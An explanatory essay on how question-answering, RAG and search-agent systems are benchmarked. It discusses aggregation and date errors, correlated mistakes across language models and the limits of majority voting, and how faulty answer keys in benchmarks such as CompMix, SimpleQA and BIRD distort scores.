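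*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) presents a benchmark of questions that a system can answer reliably only by finding every matching item, such as "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?" A system that misses one dataset and wrongly includes another would still get the right number by luck, and a test that checks only the number would count that as a success.

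### Database questions about text

The question "Which firms announced that they were buying another company in both 2012 and 2022?" is easy to answer with a database. You find the buyers in each year and keep the firms that appear in both lists. It is much harder to answer when the facts are scattered through thousands of news articles that weren't written to answer it.

*QO-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 785 questions of this type, written from 18 templates. They cover 614 corporate events, such as takeovers and changes of chief executive, in a collection of 22,984 news articles. The correct answers come from structured records, and the score is recall, with a week's leeway on dates.

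| Operation (recall, percent) | Model given the right articles | Ordinary RAG | Events extracted into a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter events by type, firm or date | 77.6 | 53.6 | 50.6 |
| Put events in order | 59.9 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
| Count or group | 56.2 | 30.0 | 51.2 |
| Link events in time | 52.3 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| Find firms that meet two conditions | 3.9 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| All questions | 52.2 | 25.2 | 37.9 |

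The RAG system averages 25.2 percent, but its scores range from 6.0 to 53.6 percent. Some of its errors come from search. The 30 passages it keeps included only about a third of the articles that supported the answers, and even 200 passages would have included only 54 percent.

But the model in the first column had all the supporting articles and still returned an empty list on 83 of the 91 questions that asked for firms meeting two conditions. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same result from two other models, one of which used about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question. They conclude that a stronger model does not remove the problem. That conclusion is based on only three models, which had to work out the overlap by reading, without running code.

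One possible remedy is the database system, in which a language model reads each article once and enters its events in a table, and an ordinary database query then finds the overlap. This raises recall on the two-condition questions to 50.9 percent. But the comparison favours the database system in two ways. Zhang and colleagues gave it a ready-made query for each template, so it never had to interpret a question. Recall also does not penalise extra items, and on 42 percent of the list questions the system returned more than twice as many items as the reference answer contained. Some of the extra items were true. For example, the system listed Trimble for 2013, and the firm did make acquisitions that year, but they were not among the 614 events.

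### Dates and changing facts

Systems that do well on TimeQuestions, which consists mostly of questions about single dated facts, still get other questions about time wrong. The corporate-news questions require finding events that are close together in time, such as a change of chief executive within 30 days of a takeover announcement. Ordinary RAG found 11.1 percent of the answers, and the model given the right articles found 52.3 percent.

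The systems commonly mistake the date of an article for the date of the event. Zhang and colleagues attribute 17.9 percent of the failures to wrong dates even when the model had the right articles. Without the week's leeway on dates, the model's overall recall drops from 52.2 to 27.7 percent. Part of the problem is that articles often give the date a deal took effect instead of the date a firm announced it.

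One of their examples is Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Demisto, which the firm announced on 19 February 2019. The database system extracted five records of the announcement. Four had the article's publication date, between 20 February and 5 March, instead of the announcement date. This error would matter little to someone who wants to know roughly when the deal happened, but a lawyer working out whether a trade came before or after the announcement could reach the wrong conclusion.

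Systems can also lose dates as they process documents. Zhang and colleagues tested GraphRAG, a design that builds a network of the people and firms in a collection and has a language model summarise parts of it. The first step captured 94.8 percent of the event dates, but only 30.9 percent appeared in the summaries that the system uses to answer questions. The summaries kept nearly all the names of firms. A fluent summary can therefore look complete but lack a detail needed to answer a question.

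The correct answers to some questions change over time. Wolfson and colleagues judged that 49.8 percent of their questions have permanent answers, 34.1 percent have answers that change every few years and 16.1 percent have answers that change every year. For about half of the questions, then, both the correct answer a model learned and the benchmark's reference answer can become outdated.

### Questions with no answer

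While building their benchmark, Wolfson and colleagues divided its questions into about 90,000 smaller ones. Workers could not answer 4,083 of these (4.5 percent) from Wikipedia, even after a second worker reviewed the doubtful cases. A system that always gives an answer, like the standard QUASAR, gets every such question wrong.

Christmann and Weikum trained the variant that can say "unknown" on examples in which the evidence lacked the answer. On CompMix, it said "unknown" to 30.3 percent of the questions. They put the accuracy of its refusals at 83.8 percent, judged by whether the evidence contained the answer. Llama 3.1, which could also decline to answer, did so for 8.9 percent of the questions. Every CompMix question has an answer, so the experiment measures how the systems respond when the search fails. It doesn't show how they would respond to a false premise, such as a question about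 what year a footballer joined a club he never played for.

The opposite mistake is to report that nothing exists when something does. All 83 empty lists in the corporate-news test were mistakes of this kind. If a compliance officer asks which of a bank's clients appear on both watchlists and receives an empty list, the officer can't tell whether there are no such clients or the system failed to compare the watchlists.

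### The ranking of three-point shooters

In 2024 Christmann and Weikum gave an example of a question they expected to remain out of reach "for quite some time". It asks for the 100 NBA players with the most three-point scores over their careers, including the years before they joined the NBA. Even one player's total can be difficult to find. For Dirk Nowitzki, they explained, a system might have to combine a table for each NBA season with figures from other websites for his earlier career, including his youth teams.

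The ranking combines most of the difficulties above. It requires obscure statistics from many pages and totals for more than 100 players, because someone with modest NBA figures may have scored heavily elsewhere. If each of the final 100 totals had a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be only a 37 percent chance that all of them were right. If the system overlooks just the tenth player, everyone below moves up a place, so the list still names 99 of the right 100 players but gets 91 of the 100 positions wrong.

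No one seems to have published a test of this exact question. The nearest established benchmark is WideSearch (2025). Its 200 questions require an agent (a system that plans and carries out its own searches) to collect facts from the web and arrange them in a table. *Web2BigTable* (2026) describes WideSearch's three measures: item F1 for individual cells, row F1 for complete rows, and the success rate, which counts only tables with every cell right.

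In the first results, reported by *InfoSeeker* (2026), single agents running on models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole table right between 0.4 and 4.5 percent of the time, and none averaged more than 34.0 percent on row F1. By July 2026, *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system in which several agents share the work, reached 56.5 percent on row F1 and 80.3 percent on item F1. That is a large improvement in about a year, but 41 percent of the rows the system returned still contained a mistake or did not belong in the table.

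Results also depend heavily on the software around the model. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several search-agent designs on GPT-5.6-Luna and reports an average item F1 of 65.8 percent on 100 WideSearch questions. ByteDance Seed lists the older GPT-5.2 at 76.8 on WideSearch, but the questions and set-ups differ, so this doesn't mean the newer model is worse. On DeepSearchQA, another test of search agents, ByteDance Seed lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.1 under one set of conditions and 41.6 under another.

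*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tests something closer to the basketball question. The benchmark has 228 tables drawn from Korean sources. The 45 hardest, 30 of which are about sports seasons, require every combination of two things, such as each team in each season. The 20 agents Jeong tested usually identified the right rows but failed to fill them in correctly. In one case the scores were 92.8 percent for finding the rows and 53.7 percent for getting whole rows right. More searching and more spending did not close the gap.

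Some of these results are encouraging for the basketball ranking, which needs only names and numbers. Jeong's agents usually got names and dates right and had the most trouble with free-text cells, which the scoring software also matched strictly. But the ranking requires adding up numbers across several leagues, while filling in Jeong's tables mainly requires finding facts that are already published.

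The prediction now looks too pessimistic about whether a system could attempt the task. QUASAR could read 30 lines of evidence, while current agents can gather large tables from the web and get most of the cells right. The agents in these tests would still have been unlikely to get all 100 places right, but most of them ran on models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones. Someone would have to compile the correct ranking by hand to test whether today's best agents can do it.

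## Do different systems fail on the same questions?

Christmann and Weikum called the gap between current scores and mission-critical needs "a shortcoming of all methods". At its strongest, this would mean that every method gets the *same* questions wrong, so adding a second system would not make up for the first one's failures. A hospital could put each question to two systems and have a pharmacist check every disagreement, but the pharmacist would miss errors where both systems gave the same wrong answer.

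A leaderboard can't show whether systems fail on the same questions, because it lists only each system's total. On CompMix, QUASAR missed 43.6 percent of the questions and GPT-4 missed 47.2 percent. The share that both missed could be anywhere from zero, in which case at least one system was always right, to 43.6 percent, in which case adding GPT-4 would have corrected none of QUASAR's errors. If their errors were independent, the share would be about 21 percent. The tables in the QUASAR paper don't report this overlap.

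### Three systems that are each right 90 percent of the time

Suppose three systems each answer 90 percent of questions correctly, and a user accepts whatever answer at least two of them give. This is a majority vote. If errors are independent, the share of questions on which two or more systems are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent, so voting removes almost three-quarters of the errors. Now suppose that 8 percent of questions defeat all three systems in the same way. Each system still gets 10 percent wrong overall, so it errs on about 2.2 percent of the remaining questions (2 ÷ 92). If those extra errors are independent, they rarely coincide, and the vote is wrong on about 8.1 percent of questions.

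| | Independent errors | 8% of questions defeat all three |
|---|---|---|
| Each system wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Two or more systems wrong | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| At least one system right | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 1 in 730 | 1 in 12 |

A leaderboard would show three scores of 90 percent in both cases. The last row matters most to a cautious user, who might skip checking an answer when all three systems agree. (It assumes that systems which are all wrong give the same wrong answer. When they give different ones, the disagreement at least warns the user.)

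The *oracle score* is the share of questions that at least one system answers correctly, so called because only an oracle could always tell which system to believe. It is an upper limit on the accuracy anyone could achieve by choosing among the systems' answers.

Two other measures compare systems in pairs. *Agreement when both are wrong* is the share of jointly missed questions on which two systems give the same wrong answer. It doesn't depend on how many questions they both miss, so a pair with a single shared mistake can score 100 percent. *Error consistency* does take account of how often failures coincide:

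error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of questions on which the two systems are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is the share we would see if their errors were independent. Two systems at 90 percent accuracy would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of questions by chance, so raw agreement between accurate systems is high even when their errors are unrelated. In the example with shared failures, they match on about 96 percent, which gives an error consistency of about 0.78.

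More voters don't necessarily solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that a majority vote approaches as the number of voters grows, for questions with two possible answers:

lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) ÷ √ρ)

In this formula, a is each voter's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ measures how strongly a common factor drives the errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If each voter is right 90 percent of the time, the lowest possible error is 0.5 percent when ρ is 0.25, 3.5 percent when ρ is 0.5, and 7.6 percent when ρ is 0.8. An unlimited number of voters with ρ at 0.5 would be wrong more often than three independent voters at the same accuracy.

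### Language models often choose the same wrong option

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar real models' errors are by comparing individual answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent.

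Some of the models are closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two. But these relationships explain only part of the agreement. In the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 points and having the same architecture raised it by about 8, while typical pairs with neither in common still agreed about 40 percent of the time.

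More accurate models were also more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. By the estimates for HELM, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74 percent of the questions they both get wrong. A buyer who pairs two of the best models may get fewer errors in total, but a larger share of the errors they have in common will go unnoticed because the models agree.

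Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They refined error consistency to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities a model assigns to all the options. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The models came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so this is weaker confirmation than a study of models from a different source would be.

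Question difficulty probably doesn't account for much of the trend, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions. Difficulty could contribute if accurate models miss mainly hard questions, since those may contain one especially tempting wrong option.

Comparing models with random choice still overstates how alike they are, because even unrelated test-takers will tend to pick the same wrong option if it looks plausible and the others look silly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this with 38 newer models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They then measured how much more often the pair shared a wrong answer than those estimates and the two models' error rates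 would predict. The average excess was about 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no excess and 1 is the maximum.

That excess was larger for pairs of models that write alike. Tieman and Markou collected answers to open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how much two models' texts had in common. The excess averaged 0.17 for pairs with the most similar texts and 0.09 for pairs with the least similar ones. This suggests that a buyer could choose a second model whose mistakes are less like the first one's, although Tieman and Markou did not test whether such pairs perform better together. The correction also hides errors that matter to users, because it subtracts the effect of wrong answers that nearly all models tend to give, which a second model won't catch.

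### A vote among 15 models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) directly tested what a vote achieves. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions about Colombian law without web access.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
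| At least one model right (oracle score) | 98.4% |

If 15 models with this average accuracy made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. The actual majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, so the errors must overlap heavily. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. That figure is hard to compare with Kim and colleagues' figures. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as full agreement.

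Majority voting scored almost ten points higher than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it "does not help", which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. An organisation with no test results for its own subject might reasonably prefer the vote to a model picked at random, but testing the models and using the best one would be better.

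They also write that the models collectively know the answer but that no unsupervised way of combining their votes recovers it. The oracle score is poor evidence that the models know the answer, because guessing raises it. If 15 models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), slightly more often than the actual oracle score. Real models don't guess independently, so luck probably contributes much less. But all 15 models missed five questions, and only one to three models answered each of another 22 correctly. If those 22 are counted as wrong because they may have been lucky guesses, the oracle score falls to 91.1 percent, barely above Gemini's score.

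The same results also count against the strongest version of the claim about all methods. Only five of the 305 questions (1.6 percent) were missed by every model, while 205 were missed by some models but not others. The five also don't show a clear gap in legal knowledge. One depends on a resolution that the models were not given, one is ambiguous, one concerns a contested doctrine, and two have "both" or "none" as the correct option. Giving a model the missing resolution would be an easy fix for the first, and a system with search might find it on its own.

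*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that all 12 of its main models missed the same 107 of 3,076 medical exam questions (3.5 percent), although a newer model classified the answer key as faulty or ambiguous for 65 of them. Even the remaining 42 are far more than chance would produce. The models' average accuracy was 82 percent. If every question were equally difficult and errors were independent, 12 models with that accuracy would all miss the same question about once in a billion questions.

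Those questions also had answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options where possible, average accuracy fell to 51 percent. The models evidently needed the options to answer many questions correctly, so the share of questions that every model gets wrong would probably be higher without them.

The share of questions that every model misses also depends on how hard the test is and how many models are included. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reports that four GPT and Claude models all missed 6 of 46 graduate-level science questions, or 13 percent. Adding another model can lower this share but never raise it, because one correct answer is enough to exclude a question. A low share among 15 models is therefore weak evidence that the two or three systems an organisation might buy will rarely fail on the same questions.

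### Answer letters and open-ended questions

Multiple-choice tests can make models appear to share gaps in knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 questions, adjusted for each model's overall ability and each question's difficulty, and then looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. For example, if several models had never learned some body of facts, they should all do badly on the questions that need it.

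The largest remaining pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. Each model answered every question four times, with the options moved to different letters. The pattern came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 percent of the time when the options were in their original order. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements. Under this stricter scoring, the remaining pattern was barely statistically significant and depended largely on pairs of near-identical models, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

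This is a good reason to shuffle the options before drawing conclusions from such tests, but it is weaker evidence against shared failure in general. Ali's test allowed for question difficulty, so it excluded shared failures on questions that are hard for every model, which are the kind a buyer would worry about. The test also recorded only whether an answer was right, so it could not detect two models choosing the same wrong option. It might have missed a moderate effect too, because when Ali simulated models with a second skill half as strong as their overall ability, the test detected that skill only about a fifth of the time.

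Models that make similar mistakes can still be useful checks on one another. Ali also found that disagreement with two larger models was a better sign that Qwen2.5-7B had made an error than disagreement among 100 of its own repeated answers.

Answer letters and lucky guesses among a few options cannot explain shared errors on open-ended questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities, such as the number of piano tuners in a city, and collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. Because the answers are numbers, one model's overestimate could in principle cancel another's underestimate.

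Fortuna and Bertalanič found that different models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 even after the researchers removed a bias common to all of them, a tendency to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. They tried 4,928 mixtures of models, and none did significantly better than a team made up of copies of that mixture's best model. They also flagged possible mistakes in 5.5 percent of the reference answers, but removing those questions hardly changed the result.

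Having copies of a model exchange answers did not help much either. After three rounds in which each copy received the others' answers and revised its own, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93 percent, but the copies' shared error barely changed. A user would have seen a near-consensus that was no more accurate. These models were fairly small, though, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and had no access to search. They were also estimating quantities, which is a different task from looking up facts.

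On factual questions, the overlap may be smaller. *HalluScore* (2026) tests models with 827 Arabic questions that they answer in their own words. Models from the same family often hallucinated on the same questions, but GPT-5's overlap with other models was frequently below 35 percent. It was this low even though the selection process favoured overlap, since the researchers kept 327 of the questions only after at least three of 17 models had hallucinated on them. Any benchmark built this way will make models look more alike than they would on questions that weren't first tested on models.

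### Does difficulty carry over from search to answer?

A RAG system fails on fewer questions overall if its search and its language model tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose each stage succeeds on 90 percent of questions, and a correct answer needs both. The system fails on 10 percent of questions if the stages fail on the same ones, and on 19 percent if they fail independently.

*Failing Forward* compares the stages using search queries from four years of TREC Deep Learning, a public evaluation for which people judged how relevant documents were to each query. The researchers identified the quarter of queries with the worst search results, the quarter with the worst answers from a language model, and the quarter on which a language model's relevance judgments differed most from people's. About half of the queries in each group were hard at that stage only. If difficulty at the three stages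 were unrelated, the share would be 56 percent (0.75 × 0.75), so the overlap is only slightly greater than chance.

This suggests that a question that is easy to search for may still be hard to answer. But the models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and answered the questions without the retrieved documents, so the comparison doesn't show how often a bad search leads to a bad answer within one system.

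*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines complete RAG systems and finds that better retrieval does not consistently improve answers. One reason it suggests is that extra evidence can distract the model, as it did with QUASAR. So when a team fixes its search, some questions that used to fail at retrieval may fail at the next stage instead.

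Conversely, a company that replaces the language model but keeps the search engine will still have most of the search failures. On CompMix, QUASAR's search missed the answer to about a quarter of the questions. A new model could answer those correctly only from what it learned in training or by chance.

### Why separately built systems make the same mistakes

Long before language models, some engineers proposed making critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and having the computers vote on each output. This works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were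 individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The students had worked separately but from the same specification, and some parts of the problem were easier to get wrong than others. Some students made the same logical mistake. In other cases, different mistakes caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Language models also find some inputs harder than others, and they learn from much of the same text.

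*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) offers some evidence that systems trained on common text make similar errors. Four model families gave 12,000 answers to questions about 300 writing systems, and their errors skewed in nearly the same directions. The paper attributes this to the web text all four learned from. That is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that varies the training text.

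*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests that developers may also make models more alike by using the same basic architecture and fine-tuning them on human feedback. Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is built into the calculation, because each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, which is the same for all three models. Forecasters who always gave probabilities close to 50 percent, with small unrelated variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

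A model can also repeat a common association instead of a less familiar fact. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a model that was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, the best-known society in the field, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Any model that has learned to connect computer scientists with the better-known society could make the same mistake, and a vote among such models would then select the wrong answer.

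For other questions, the fact may be too obscure for any of the models to have retained. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) examines 124 questions, each requiring several linked facts, that eight models all failed. It attributes 52 percent of the failures to obscure facts and 26 percent to dates, populations and other numbers. In another 15 percent, the answers differed from the expected ones only in format, such as "NBC" instead of "National Broadcasting Company". The models were small enough to run on local machines, so larger ones would probably have retained some of the missing facts.

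Search can supply such facts, but systems that search the same sources will also have the same gaps. Three of the systems that Christmann and Weikum compared with QUASAR use the same sources as it does, Wikidata and Wikipedia. QUASAR also takes the code for its first three stages from one of them, EXPLAIGNN. The three systems answered 41 to 44 percent of CompMix questions correctly and 28 to 30 percent of CRAG questions. Similar scores don't prove that they missed the same questions, but none of them could retrieve an answer missing from both sources.

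Organisations can do little about what a commercial model learned in training, but they can choose a second system that searches different material. CompMix can't show how much this would help, because all its answers come from Wikidata or Wikipedia.

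## How much of the measured error is the benchmark's own?

One CompMix question asks for Elton John's debut album. The reference answer is *Goodbye Yellow Brick Road*, but the right answer is *Empty Sky*, so a system loses a point for answering correctly and gains one for repeating the benchmark's mistake.

An error rate is only as accurate as the reference answers and grading behind it. Christmann and Weikum believed that the gap they described was not due to the data alone, and that a careful person with open sources could answer practically every question of this kind. Several groups have since checked benchmarks closely enough to partly test both beliefs.

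### How far a faulty answer key can move a score

Suppose a benchmark marks 9 percent of a system's answers wrong, roughly the rate in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, and 5 percent of the reference answers are themselves wrong. In the best case, the system answered all of those questions correctly and lost the points unfairly, so its true error rate is 4 percent. In the worst case, it gave the same wrong answer as the reference every time, and its true error rate is 14 percent. In general:

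measured error − faulty share ≤ true error ≤ measured error + faulty share

Mistakes in the reference answers can make a system's measured error higher or lower than its true error, depending on how they arose. A system is unlikely to reproduce an annotator's typing error, so such errors mostly make systems look worse than they are. But if the annotator copied a mistake from a popular web page, the system may have learned it from the same page, and its wrong answer would be marked correct.

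Faulty reference answers can distort the gap between two systems' scores by twice as much as they distort either score. On a question with a faulty reference, the worse system may wrongly gain credit while the better one wrongly loses it, so if 5 percent of the references are faulty, the measured gap can be off by up to 10 percentage points.

### A system from the QUASAR comparison, checked by hand

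SPAGHETTI, the strong earlier system that tied with QUASAR on CompMix, runs on GPT-4 and also combines Wikidata with Wikipedia's text and tables. Its score of 56.5 percent counts only exact matches with the reference answer. In *SPAGHETTI*, Zhang, Semnani and colleagues (2024) also graded it in three more forgiving ways. They counted answers that contained the reference, had GPT-4 decide whether answer and reference agreed, and had an expert look up 100 questions online.

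| Grading on CompMix (percent correct) | GPT-3.5, from memory | GPT-4, from memory | SPAGHETTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 36.1 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| Answer contains the reference | 54.2 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 judges the match | 69.9 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Expert check of 100 questions | 74 | 81 | 92 |

In the expert's sample, SPAGHETTI matched the reference exactly on 60 questions. The other 40 break down as follows:

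- 21 answers were correct but worded differently from the reference, or fuller than it. For example, the system put quotation marks around *O Alquimista*.
- 7 were correct answers to questions that had more than one.
- 4 were correct where the reference was wrong.
- 3 questions had no answer, such as "FC Cincinnati soccer club?"
- 5 answers were wrong.

Even the last five are not all clear-cut. One depends on whether the best-actress Oscar "in 1952" means the one presented that year or the one for that year's films. Another comes from an incorrect Wikipedia link that credited a book published by Blas de Robles to his son Francisco.

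The benchmark and its grading account for 35 of the 40 apparent errors. This is consistent with the belief that the data alone can't explain the gap, but on this sample the method explains very little of it. The sample is small, so a score of 92 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 85 to 96 percent. The researchers were also checking their own system, which may have made them lenient.

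The warning about mission-critical use is still just as relevant. Christmann and Weikum described 80 or 90 percent as a level that systems had yet to reach, but one system in their own table may already have reached it. That system still got about one answerable question in 20 wrong.

The regrading casts doubt on Christmann and Weikum's main result, that a small model with good search could beat GPT-4. On CompMix, QUASAR scored 56.4 percent and GPT-4 scored 52.8 percent. When GPT-4 judges whether answers match, its own score rises to 78.4 percent, so QUASAR would need to gain 22 points to stay level. QUASAR would probably gain less than GPT-4 did, because its fine-tuning taught it the benchmark's answer format. GPT-4 was well ahead on CRAG, where Christmann and Weikum graded the answers by hand because the reference answers came in so many formats. QUASAR's lead on TimeQuestions is much larger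 than on CompMix and would be harder to overturn.

There is also evidence that the method causes part of the error. In the thesis, Christmann reports a test of QUASAR's search, set to find as much as possible and keep any number of lines. It found the reference answer for 86.5 percent of CompMix questions. Christmann calls this figure a "loose upper bound", and some of the matches may be accidental. The sources should contain the remaining answers too, because a crowdworker found each one there. The search may have missed the page, or the page may word the answer differently. After BM25 cut the material to 1,000 lines, it contained the answer for only 76 percent of the development questions, so this cut seems to discard about one answer in ten.

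### Shared names and exact numbers

Ambiguity is a particular problem in questions about obscure subjects, and it accounts for some of the errors that systems make on them. In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found that 8 to 30 percent of the long-tail questions in three popular benchmarks, PopQA, WITQA and EntityQA, name a person or thing that shares its name with another. When they rewrote the questions to make clear which one was meant, accuracy rose by up to 24.7 percent. Systems with search gained much more than models working from memory.

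A cleaned benchmark is fairer to the systems, but it may be less like real use, because employees ask ambiguous questions too. If a firm has two contracts with companies called Miller, someone will ask about "the Miller contract", and a good system should notice the ambiguity.

SimpleQA, the test behind the AI Overviews study, has also been cleaned. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced its 4,326 questions to 1,000. Most of the removed questions were not wrong, but many relied on the same source as another question or on websites whose publishers restrict AI companies' use of their pages. Others were near-duplicates. For example, 119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that had never learned those dates could lose almost 3 points for one gap in its knowledge. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024),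 which introduced SimpleQA, gives the large number of questions as a reason to expect stable scores, but scores can be stable from run to run and still depend too much on a few topics.

Haas and colleagues checked the reference answers to the 1,218 questions left after earlier filtering. They compared each answer with the pages cited for it and with the answers of several models that could search the web. They dropped 145 questions (12 percent) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and corrected some others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 percent. The share of bad questions in the original benchmark may be lower than 12 percent, because the earlier filtering favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which can happen when the reference answer is faulty.

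They then relaxed the grading of numbers. The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure, so the grader had rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 when the reference answer was 2,111,578. When they accepted a range for each number instead, Gemini's score rose again, to 58.4 percent. The range for the castle is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so an answer that is off by 100,000 visitors now counts as correct. That is sensible for trivia, but accounting would need a stricter rule.

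Finally, Haas and colleagues removed 73 of the easiest questions to keep the test hard, which brought Gemini's score back down to 55.6 percent, close to its 55.1 percent on the original SimpleQA. The scores are similar because the effects of the cleaning and the selection cancelled out. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the original references were sound, although Webb suggested it did when defending the AI Overviews study.

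### Real errors among the false ones

Researchers tend to retire a benchmark once the best models score 90 to 95 percent, assuming that the remaining errors are mostly caused by flaws in the benchmark. Vendrow et al. (2025) tested that assumption on 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to answer. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

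On three reading comprehension benchmarks, where the system receives a passage and answers questions about it, 77 to 91 percent of the models' apparent errors came from the benchmark. A worker had created one question, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question. On a test of common sense, the benchmark caused only 10 percent of the apparent errors.

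Nearly every model still made real errors on nearly every cleaned benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, got 5 of the 557 cleaned reading questions wrong, and one version of GPT-4o got 16 wrong. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". They answered that "it" was the pen.

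When asked which of two events happened second, three models usually named the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and those models failed more than 85 percent of them. This defect matters a great deal to a lawyer reconstructing a sequence of events, but in the original benchmark it would have been a handful of real failures among many caused by faults in the benchmark itself.

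These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well pass these tests. Nobody inspected a question if every model gave the same wrong answer as the reference, so the number of faulty questions found is a minimum. The number of real errors may also be a minimum.

### When half of the answer key is faulty

Business questions often go to a company's own database. Text-to-SQL systems translate these questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and a person writes the benchmark's reference query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found faults in 52.8 percent of the 498 questions they checked in BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and in 62.8 percent of the 121 they checked in Spider 2.0-Snow.

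They first had an AI agent run trial queries on each database and report anything suspicious. Two researchers then judged each report independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. They also searched by hand for more cases of the recurring errors.

One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. A Spider question asks for the weather within 5 kilometres of a point, but the reference query swaps latitude and longitude. Ambiguous questions also count as faulty, so a fault doesn't always mean the reference result is wrong.

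If 52.8 percent of references are faulty, a measured error of 38 percent is compatible with a true error anywhere from 0 to 91 percent, so the bound is useless. To find out how the faults affected real scores, Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 systems on both versions. A system called CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to first, so half of its apparent errors had come from faults in the benchmark. At least one system's score fell by 7 percent of its earlier value on the corrected questions, so some faulty references had probably raised its score. The old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. A sample of 100 questions is too small to show which system is best, but a buyer who had relied on the original ranking would have had little reason to choose CHESS.

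### Scores that are too high

Multiple-choice benchmarks can make a system look better than it is if it has seen the questions before or if the options give away the answer. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked 12 such benchmarks for these two problems and for breaches of 19 rules that teachers follow when they write exams.

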